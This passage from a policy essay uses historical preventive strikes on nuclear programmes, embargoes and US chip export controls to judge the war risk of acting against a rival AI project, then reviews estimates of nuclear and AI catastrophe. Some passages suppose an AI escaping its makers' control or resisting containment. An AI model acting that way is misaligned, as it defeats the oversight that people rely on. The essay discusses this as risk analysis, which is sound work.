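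So the option the Joint Chiefs preferred was more dangerous than they realised. The blockade ended when Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. This is only a partial counterexample to titotal's view that governments almost never give in to ultimatums, because Khrushchev got concessions and gave up weapons in Cuba rather than a programme at home. The peaceful ending does not show that the gamble was wise, because if Kennedy's lower figure was right, one in three such gambles would end in war.

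### China's bomb, 1963 and 1964

Kennedy was also deeply worried about China, which was close to becoming the fifth nuclear power. According to Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, his options included striking Chinese plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson later reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to Strangle the Baby in the Cradle*. In July 1963 Kennedy had Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, find out whether Khrushchev would join or at least tolerate action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest.

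The case for striking China's nuclear programme weakened when American officials asked how much a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued in 1964 that American superiority was so great that China would stay cautious even with a small arsenal. A strike would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and the United States could not be sure it had found all the plants. In September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

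The test showed how a strike might have failed. American analysts had expected a plutonium device, but the Chinese one used uranium, from a plant that the analysts had thought unfinished. Bombers relying on the best available intelligence might have concentrated on the wrong target. The planner's political forecast has proved more accurate. China announced on the day of the test that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years. Still, a strike on a Chinese data centre would be so dangerous today because China has nuclear weapons. Any assessment of the benefits of restraint in 1964 should also include that danger, although delaying China's programme by a few years would hardly have removed it.

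### Osirak, 1981

Advocates of preventive strikes most often point to Israel's raid on Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. After the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have had "three, four, five bombs", and he spoke of another Holocaust. His government had argued about an attack for years, and the deputy prime minister and the head of the Mossad intelligence service had opposed it. Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* recounts that Israel first tried diplomacy with France and the United States, then sabotaged the reactor core in a French port. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had run, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

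Israel risked war by raiding Iraq's reactor, but Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not open a second front. It did not fire missiles at Israel until 1991, when it aimed at the Israeli reactor at Dimona and missed. It is much less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, though Israel claimed a delay of at least ten years.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Dan Reiter doubts that there was much for the attack on Osiraq to delay. Even an advanced bomb design needs about 5 kg of plutonium. Israel estimated that the reactor could make 8 kg a year, France 4 kg, Iraq 2 kg and the CIA 1 kg. To get enough for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times in front of resident French technicians. If the technicians had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

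The raid also changed what Saddam wanted. According to Reiter, Saddam brought his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, partly because inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

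Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, uranium enrichment. The programme was badly run, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. She and Reiter disagree about when Iraq began seeking a bomb. Reiter cites the physicist Khidhir Hamza's claim that Saddam had ordered one as early as 1979, but other Iraqi insiders have called Hamza a liar. If Saddam did give that order, the raid sped up an existing plan rather than creating one.

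Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case that the raid worked. He argued that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991 because the raid had pushed it into enriching uranium, which it never mastered. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumed 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate, and that Iraq had not solved the problems of designing a weapon in any case. Reiter seems right. If Iraq could not have had a bomb by 1991 either way, the raid can't be credited with saving the coalition from one or blamed for giving Saddam one. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait ended the programme, because he lost the war that followed and UN inspectors then dismantled what they found. Jafar thought the enrichment centrifuges would have been ready by 1993 or 1994.

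### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from weapons grade and enough for ten bombs if enriched further (Murphy 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Officials disagreed about whether it intended to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, saw no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. According to Just Security's *Why War?*, American intelligence judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel believed it was speeding up work towards one.

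Iran seems to have hoped that being close to having a nuclear weapon would protect it. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran's attempts to use that status as a threat brought on the attack it wanted to avoid. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. Over twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

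In the short run, the attackers seemed to have judged the risk of retaliation correctly. CSIS's *Inside Trump’s Strike on Iran’s Nuclear Program* forecast that Iran would avoid a large attack on the United States, and Iran's main direct response was a strike on the American base at Al Udeid in Qatar. But that autumn, EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, reported fears across the Middle East that another round of fighting would be far more destructive.

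That round began on 28 February 2026, and President Trump launched it partly to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. The two sides reached a truce in April but no settlement. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) found that Iran was still disrupting the strait in late August. Anyone who had judged the 2025 strikes by their first month would have missed most of the harm. It is debatable how much of the 2026 war to blame on those strikes, since the United States and Israel might have gone to war anyway. But the strikes left Iran's uranium unaccounted for, which gave them a reason to attack again.

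Estimates of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme varied widely, often along political lines. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) described an early report from the Pentagon's intelligence agency that put the setback at a few months. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* cites estimates of "one to two years" from the Pentagon a week later and "many years" from Israel's atomic energy commission.

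The most informative later evidence comes from a May 2026 Reuters report, published by Ynet as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Before the 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, a delay of roughly half a year. Two months of much heavier war in 2026 did not change the estimate, partly because American forces had concentrated on conventional targets and partly because few nuclear targets remained that they could destroy easily and safely.

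These figures measure how long a bomb would take once Iran decides to build one, not when or whether it will decide, which the strikes probably also affected. Sharifi, in *With War In Limbo*, reports that influential Iranian officials now openly call for a bomb, and that the death of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, has weakened the taboo against one. Michael Eisenstadt, whose analysis Iran International summarises, also sees a reason for restraint. Iran is so exposed to sabotage and air strikes that it may prefer to keep the option open without using it. The killing of Iranian scientists may also have delayed Iran by more than the estimates allow. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that know-how can be destroyed even though knowledge can't be bombed.

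The loss of inspection is easier to establish. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran may therefore need longer to build a bomb than before the strikes, but other governments are less likely to notice if it starts.

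### What the wider record shows

Five episodes are too few to generalise from, and they are the famous ones. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They tested what made such episodes more likely and found that a history of violent conflict between the two states mattered a great deal. In the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), the estimated effect of that history is 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other researchers later reproduced the figure from the original data.

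More surprisingly, they found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. States accepted serious consequences when they thought the other side might actually use the bomb. This is worrying for AI policy, because a government that saw a rival's AI project as a mortal threat might also discount the risk of war. There are two reasons to apply the finding cautiously. The targets were not nuclear powers, so the retaliation attackers risked was milder than a nuclear power could threaten. The study also groups actual attacks with those that leaders merely considered, so it is not well suited to detecting cases where fear of war stopped an attack at the last moment. Fuhrmann's own survey of the cases lists the expected military consequences as one reason the United States did not attack the Chinese and North Korean programmes.

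*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The strikes that caused the longest delays came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. When Israel destroyed reactors that had not yet started up in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, each country had one main facility and was far from having a bomb. Iran had several sites and a stock of nearly weapons-grade material when it was attacked in 2025, and the strikes delayed its programme by about six months.

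Fuhrmann also lists the attacks that governments seriously considered and then dropped. The last column adds what became of the target.

| Who considered an attack | Target | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 1963–64 | First test in 1964 |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | An arsenal that Israel has never acknowledged |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Six bombs, which South Africa later dismantled |
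| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | First tests in 1998 |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | First device in 1974, weapons tests in 1998 |
| South Korea, then the United States | North Korea | 1991 and 1994 | First test in 2006 |

Some states came close to using force. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann thinks the raid might well have led to war. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the 1994 crisis with North Korea, later said of its weapons programme that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

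All six targets ended up with nuclear weapons, so the immediate fear behind each plan was well founded. Iraq, Syria and Iran, the three countries whose programmes Israel or the United States bombed in surprise peacetime attacks, have not built one so far. Other factors explain part of this difference, since attackers choose targets they think they can destroy, and a lost war and UN inspections stopped Iraq's programme. Iran's programme remains unresolved. The raids on Iraq and Syria did not lead to war, but the attack on Iran led to a much larger war within nine months. Three cases are too few to give a usable estimate of the risk of war, particularly as governments have surely considered other attacks that remain secret.

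The deeper fear behind these plans was that the new nuclear power would use its weapons. None of the six has done so, and neither did the Soviet Union, the seventh case. But even if the chance of each using a nuclear weapon by now had been 35%, independently of the others, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). The record alone therefore cannot rule out that restraint carried a very large risk each time. Lesser harms followed in some cases. Pakistan's chief centrifuge scientist, for example, later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

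### How far the lessons carry over

Survivorship bias also makes the absence of nuclear war less reassuring. If a hundred worlds each went through the Cuban crisis with a one-in-three chance of a war that left no historians, about 67 would come through. Scholars in those worlds would see no nuclear war and might conclude that the danger had been slight, but they would see the same record if the chance had been one in a thousand. The bias is weaker for less destructive wars. A war with a handful of detonations would have left plenty of people to write about it, so the lack of small nuclear wars since 1945 is some evidence about the risk of such wars. Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* calls explaining the absence of a thermonuclear war "a daunting task", and scholars still disagree about how much credit deterrence deserves. Studying close calls partly gets around survivorship bias, because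 the people involved can describe how few things had to go differently for war to break out.

Another difficulty is that almost every actual attack fell on a country without nuclear weapons, whereas the most likely target of an AI strike has hundreds. Fuhrmann found only a few cases in which anyone seriously considered striking a nuclear power's facilities, such as the Soviet Union's plans against China in 1969. The only attack he records is Iraq's missile fire at Dimona during a war. The successful raids on Iraq and Syria therefore offer little guidance on how Beijing or Washington would respond. The many attacks that never happened are more relevant, and they suggest that leaders become much more careful when the other side can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their caution may have been justified, but we can't know because those attacks were never tried.

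AI projects also differ from reactors in ways that affect how long a strike would delay them. Iran's uranium survived the bombing because it was probably deep underground. A finished AI model would be even harder to destroy once it had been copied to other sites. The chips are a better target. Like centrifuges, they are expensive and slow to replace for a state under export controls, so an early strike on a training cluster might cause a real delay. A six-month delay matters little in a nuclear rivalry that lasts for decades. In a field that moves as quickly as AI, it could matter a great deal if researchers or diplomats used the time, but hardly at all if another laboratory was only six months behind.

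Intelligence on a rival's AI programme would probably be worse than in the nuclear cases. Analysts misjudged when the Soviet Union would get the bomb and what material China's bomb would use, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Those analysts at least knew which materials a bomb needs, whereas nobody has a comparable list for superintelligence. On the other hand, attackers in Iraq and Iran lost the benefit of international inspectors on the ground. A strike on an AI project would not carry that risk today, because there are no such inspectors, but it would if governments agreed on inspections.

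Advocates of accepting some war risk can fairly object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb does nothing until a leader decides to use it, and the threat of retaliation is a reason not to. An AI that escaped its makers' control might not respond to deterrence at all, so the fact that seven nuclear powers held back is weak evidence that an unrestrained AI project would turn out as well. The record is better evidence of what using force achieves and risks. Strikes on weapons programmes have usually delayed them by months or a few years, and the attackers often learned only later how much danger they had run.

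## Do sanctions and export controls make war more likely?

A government can try to slow a rival without using force by refusing to sell it what it needs. The United States has done this to China since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Such restrictions can lead to war if the target expects to keep growing weaker and decides to fight while it still can. This is the commitment problem again, except that one state is causing the other's decline on purpose. Restrictions can also start a cycle of retaliation, in which each side adds more until one may eventually run out of economic measures and turn to military ones.

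Sanctions and export controls can also help prevent war. A president who feels pressure to act against a rival can impose sanctions instead of ordering an attack, and a rival that lacks fuel or chips may be too weak to start a war. But a state that is getting weaker also has a reason to attack before it weakens further. Whether restrictions make war more likely depends largely on how fast they weaken the state and what it would have to give up to get them lifted.

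### Japan, 1941

In July 1941 Japan, already four years into a war with China, moved troops into southern French Indochina, from which it could reach British Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan could no longer pay for American oil. The freeze cut off 80% of the oil Japan needed, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record 2009), a study for the US Army War College.

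Roosevelt may not have meant to stop the oil completely. Friar Musings' *When Dialogue Became Distraction*, a blog account of the diplomacy, describes how Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, held up the licences Japan needed while his superior, Cordell Hull, was away from Washington. Historians disagree about how much Roosevelt knew. If he knew little, an official who controlled licences helped move the country towards war, which is the sort of divided responsibility Wiener warned about.

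Washington wanted to deter Japan from advancing further, but it had avoided an oil embargo until then for fear of provoking an advance. According to a U.S. State Department paper, officials had expected an embargo to lead Japan to attack British or Dutch colonies rather than the United States, though such an attack might then draw the United States into war. On 24 July Roosevelt told the Japanese ambassador that if Japan tried to seize Dutch oil, the Dutch would resist and the British would help them.

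American officials foresaw the attack on the colonies, but many did not believe that Japan would also attack the United States, because Japan was bound to lose. Record quotes Acheson's view before Pearl Harbor that "no rational Japanese could believe" such an attack would end in anything but disaster. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, also trusted the Japanese to have the good sense not to attack. They were right that Japan would lose, but they paid too little attention to how Japan's leaders viewed the alternative of staying at peace.

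Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Its navy gave an earlier limit, warning that Japan would be unable to support its forces anywhere in the Pacific by late 1942 or early 1943, according to Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War*. A document described by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, shows that by 12 September the Minister of War was telling students to economise because of the embargo. On 5 November the leadership agreed to go to war in early December if talks had failed by then.

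Japan could fight at once, fight later or accept the American terms. The embargo made fighting later much less attractive, because each month of waiting used up oil the fleet would need. The choice between fighting at once and settling also depended on the terms, which required Japan to withdraw from both Indochina and China. Record thinks no self-respecting Japanese leader could have accepted this, because it meant giving up the empire and depending on American trade.

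Historians still argue about whether the embargo caused the attack or only affected its timing. Pearl Harbor revisionists say that Roosevelt froze Japan's assets to goad it into attacking and so get the United States into the war in Europe. The historian Robert Butow, writing in Prologue Magazine in 1996, accused them of disregarding the rules of scholarship. But the embargo could have caused the attack even if Roosevelt did not intend it to.

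Record combines the two views, arguing that the embargo "provoked rather than cowed Japan" and that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941 because of Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Germany. There is good evidence for the second claim. Japan's leaders had decided on 2 July, before the freeze, to push south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. They also had a deadline unrelated to oil, because their planners expected the Japanese fleet, about 70% as large as the American one in 1941, to be only about 30% as large by 1944 as new American ships entered service.

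Even so, an embargo that only changed the date could have mattered a great deal. Japan was counting on Germany to win in Europe. It attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, two days after the Soviet army began the counter-offensive that drove the Germans back from Moscow. A Japanese government with enough oil to wait until spring would have had to reconsider. It might have attacked anyway, but "probably inevitable" still allows for the embargo having made a difference. Suppose the chance of war by the end of 1942 was 80% without an embargo and 95% with one. The embargo would then have added 15 percentage points of risk.

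### North Korea, 1994

In the spring of 1994, North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The spent fuel contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Clinton administration prepared to ask the UN Security Council for sanctions that would tighten in stages, and North Korea announced that "sanctions mean war".

Nobody could tell whether this was a bluff, so the administration had to prepare for war before imposing sanctions, even though sanctions were supposed to be the alternative to force. American commanders had estimated that the first 90 days of a war would kill or wound 52,000 Americans and 490,000 South Korean soldiers. William Perry, the defence secretary, wanted reinforcements in place before any sanctions took effect, but he worried that North Korea might take their arrival as the start of an invasion and attack first.

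On 16 June 1994 Clinton was meeting his advisers to choose how many troops to send to South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung had agreed to freeze the nuclear programme. That October the two governments signed a deal that held for eight years. North Korea shut the reactor down in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making bombs.

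The sanctions never came into force, so the crisis does not show whether North Korea would have fought over them. North Korea did accept terms. Washington asked Kim to give up a reactor and offered him something in return, whereas it had asked Tokyo to give up most of an empire. The threat of sanctions may also have helped persuade Kim, although he may have wanted a deal from the start.

### The statistical record

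Statistical studies can compare many more cases. The best known, *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (Lektzian and Sprecher, 2007), found that military force becomes significantly more likely after one state sanctions another, and that democracies that impose sanctions are especially likely to end up in a militarised dispute.

One explanation for how sanctions can lead to war treats them as signals of resolve. A sanction that hurts the sender as well as the target shows that the sender cares enough to accept the harm. Elected leaders face pressure from businesses and voters to design sanctions that don't hurt their own country, so the target may doubt their resolve and refuse to concede. But the leaders have also committed themselves in public, and voters may punish them for backing down, so force becomes the obvious next step.

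Even if sanctions make militarised disputes much more likely, they may add only a little to the risk of war. Scholars count threats and shows of force as disputes, as well as fighting, and most disputes end without anyone being killed. Suppose that two rivals have a 2% chance of a dispute each year, that one dispute in fifty becomes a war, and that sanctions triple the chance of a dispute. The yearly risk of war then rises by 0.08 percentage points, from 0.04% to 0.12%. These figures are invented, and the increase would be larger if disputes that follow sanctions were more likely than others to escalate.

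The multiplier may be misleading, because governments mostly sanction countries they are already quarrelling with. Imagine 1,000 pairs of states, of which 100 are hostile and each have a 10% chance of fighting, while the other 900 each have a 0.1% chance. If half the hostile pairs use sanctions and the sanctions have no effect, 10% of the sanctioned pairs will fight, compared with about 0.6% of the rest. Someone who compared only those two rates would wrongly conclude that sanctions make fighting about sixteen times more likely. Researchers try to correct for hostility using past disputes, alliances and trade, but those measures may not reflect what officials know about a worsening relationship.

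Threats that work also distort the evidence. A target that is willing to give in will often do so before the sender imposes anything, as North Korea arguably did, so studies of imposed sanctions are left with the most stubborn targets. Both distortions make sanctions look more dangerous than they are. On the other hand, governments may avoid sanctions when they think the target would fight over them, as Washington did with Japanese oil until 1941. If so, the record contains few of the most dangerous cases and may understate the risk to a state that ignored this caution. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* that scholars still cannot convincingly explain why states use sanctions. Without that explanation, it is hard to correct for how states choose their targets.

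*Sanctioning violence* (Peterson and Drury, 2011) argues that sanctioned countries are more likely to face military violence from states that had no part in the sanctions, because sanctions lower the barriers to attacking them. It also summarises earlier research as showing that senders are more likely to use force against their targets. At Pearl Harbor, by contrast, the target attacked the sender. The statistics are therefore weak evidence about the main fear over chip controls, that China would start a war because the United States had denied it technology.

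### Chip controls and China's countermeasures

American export rules have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule but closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

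Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed and precision. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that the chips could end up in China. Many American companies are exempt from this second requirement.

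This could matter a great deal to Chinese laboratories. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026). How much of that computing power China loses will depend on enforcement.

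China has retaliated against chip controls before. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It put controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce, and both governments suspended some of their measures. The United States suspended a rule that extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that this suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, when China's pause on the wider rare-earth controls also expires.

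The November rule has tested the truce. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule. But a week later, China extended its pause on the minerals ban. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

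China's draft controls of October 2026 on 23 AI technologies are harder to classify. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links them to competition with Washington. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not aimed at any country. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive state data and agents that serve national defence. It would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites and apps, or technology that is already public. American laboratories have little need for Chinese models, so the draft would be far weaker retaliation than withholding gallium.

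Four years of chip controls have produced a cycle of retaliation, but it has stayed economic, and both sides have been able to reverse it. Each had something the other badly needed, which gave both a reason to bargain. That restraint may fade as China tries to make its own advanced chips and Western countries look for other sources of rare earths. As each succeeds, the other loses a way to apply pressure without weapons.

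China's position also differs from Japan's in 1941. Japan's fleet could not sail without oil, and Japan's leaders could calculate roughly when it would have to stop. China's economy and armed forces can run without the best AI chips, and it has domestic chips to fall back on. It has no comparable deadline unless its leaders come to believe that superintelligence is close and that the United States will build it first. The controls could then look like a deliberate attempt to make China's decline permanent. The United States has also named no concession that would end the controls, so China faces no humiliating demand like the one made of Japan, but it has no obvious way to get the restrictions lifted.

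### Taiwan's factories

Critics of export controls argue that China has less reason to protect Taiwan's chip factories, which also supply American companies, if it cannot buy their chips. A war that destroyed the factories would then hurt the United States more than China, whereas under free trade it would hurt both. In Fearon's model, the controls reduce China's losses from a war.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, takes this further in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He imagines China concluding that American companies are close to artificial general intelligence and are using chips from Taiwan to reach it. China might then act against Taiwan when it would not otherwise have considered doing so. On this view, China could destroy Taiwan's chip factories to stop the American programme without bombing a data centre in the United States.

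Japan went to war partly to capture oil, and its engineers got many of the captured Dutch wells working again. China would gain much less by capturing Taiwan's chip factories, which depend on foreign machines, software and spare parts that would stop arriving. China would be more likely to attack to deny others the chips than to get them for itself.

Supporters of export controls think the controls make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan less likely. Advanced AI could help China plan operations, guide drones and find weaknesses in networks. If controls delay these uses, Chinese leaders would be less confident of winning, and Taiwan and the United States would have longer to prepare. CNAS recommends ensuring that American technology does not aid China's AI development, but also warns that the race towards AGI could raise the risk of military conflict.

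Triolo answers that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have little or no connection to its armed forces. He sees no evidence that firms with military ties would move sensitive data to foreign cloud services, and he thinks no government would allow it. This objection is stronger against the November rule, which targets rented computing, than against controls on chips entering China. But it isn't decisive even against the rule, because an army could adapt a model that a civilian company had trained abroad.

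Both effects on Taiwan are plausible but probably small for now. China's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry, and China would still lose a great deal if Taiwan's factories stopped, because most of the chips it buys from them are ordinary ones that the controls do not cover. AI is also only one of many things that would decide an invasion. The balance could change quickly if leaders in Beijing began to expect a decisive American lead. The controls would then make war more attractive by increasing what China stood to lose by waiting, at the same time as they did the most to make an invasion harder by slowing Chinese military AI.

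### The effect on AI risk

The argument for accepting any added risk of war is that export controls may make an AI catastrophe less likely. They limit China's computing power, which slows its frontier laboratories and leaves fewer projects close to building a dangerous system. They also protect the American lead, and Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could give up part of that lead for the sake of safety. The United States might also offer China chip exports in negotiations. The controls seem to have had some effect on the lead. AsiaOne credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

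Triolo thinks the controls increase AI risk. He argues that they intensify the race and that no global safety regime can work without China, which has little reason to cooperate with a government trying to hold its industry back. He wrote in 2025 that American policy would keep blocking progress on such a regime. That now looks too strong, because in September 2026, with controls still in force, the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. Talks are still a long way from agreed limits, though, and the November rule may make limits harder to agree on.

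How much export controls reduce AI risk, if at all, depends mainly on what American companies do with their lead. The controls could reduce the risk meaningfully if companies spend six extra months on safety, but the export rules do not require them to. If companies use the time to build more powerful systems sooner, the controls mostly change which country's laboratory takes the risk first.

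## How likely are the two catastrophes, and how far can a policy move them?

Published estimates of how likely a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe is rest on a short historical record, on models of how things could go wrong and, mostly, on the judgement of people who have thought hard about the question. They differ by factors of ten or more. Nearly all of them describe the total risk, but a government deciding whether to threaten a data centre or restrict chips needs to know how much its policy would change that total.

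### Estimating the risk of nuclear war

The simplest way to estimate the risk of nuclear war is to look at how often it has happened. Nobody has attacked with a nuclear weapon since 1945. If the chance of an attack were the same every year, at *p*, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one would be (1 − *p*)^81. That comes to 92% if *p* is 0.1% and 44% if *p* is 1%, so the absence of attacks would not be very surprising in either case. The chance falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 3.6%. The record is therefore evidence against a very high annual risk, although survivorship bias weakens that evidence, and it can't distinguish between lower estimates such as 0.1% and 1%. Great-power war has happened once or not at all since 1945, depending on whether the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea counts.

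Near misses add some information, because an analyst can list the crises that might have ended in nuclear war and estimate how likely each was to do so. If there have been five since 1945 and each had a 2% chance, the average risk was about 0.1% a year. With a 20% chance each, it was about 1.4%. The result depends almost entirely on the probability guessed for each crisis, and Kennedy and Bundy disagreed widely even about a crisis they had managed together.

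Engineers use fault trees to study accidents too rare to estimate from past cases. They start from the accident, work back through the failures that would have to combine to cause it, and estimate the probability of each. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler applied the method to inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. To take an invented example, suppose a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years, officers have a 10% chance of reporting it as a real attack, and the leader then has a 5% chance of launching before anyone finds the mistake. The risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05% a year. Researchers can check the rate of false alarms against records, but not the chance that a leader would launch, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. The tree also leaves out wars that leaders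 start on purpose.

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier tournaments. They asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the specialists' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Those with high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers and the collapse of arms control. Those with low estimates cited the success of deterrence, and some argued that so many deaths would require a large exchange aimed at cities.

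It is hard to tell how accurate such forecasts are. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' accuracy comes from questions that resolved within six months. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) adds that forecasters normally calibrate themselves against many past outcomes, but nuclear weapons have almost never been used. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but the estimate itself implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

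### Why AI risk has no base rate

There are no comparable past events to count for AI. No system has yet been able to take control of the future from humanity, so the lack of past takeovers is little evidence about what a system with that ability would do. Analysts can reach opposite answers depending on which events they treat as similar. Most new technologies have not ended civilisation, but less intelligent species have often fared badly once humans arrived. Kempkey and colleagues express the escalation of a small war into a great-power war as a product of conditional rates, but they refuse to do the same for loss of control over AI because they consider the mechanisms too speculative for even rough numbers.

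Smaller AI disasters may come before a catastrophe. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the non-profit behind the nuclear survey, asked its standing panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median AI expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Researchers would learn something from a few such events about how AI systems fail and how quickly people contain them, but they might learn much less about a system capable enough to resist being contained.

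### The published estimates

The table below compares the main estimates. The oldest are Toby Ord's personal judgements in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which many later writers took as a starting point. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also run by FRI, superforecasters and specialists estimated both risks. In 2023 Katja Grace and her co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. FRI's 2026 panel gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

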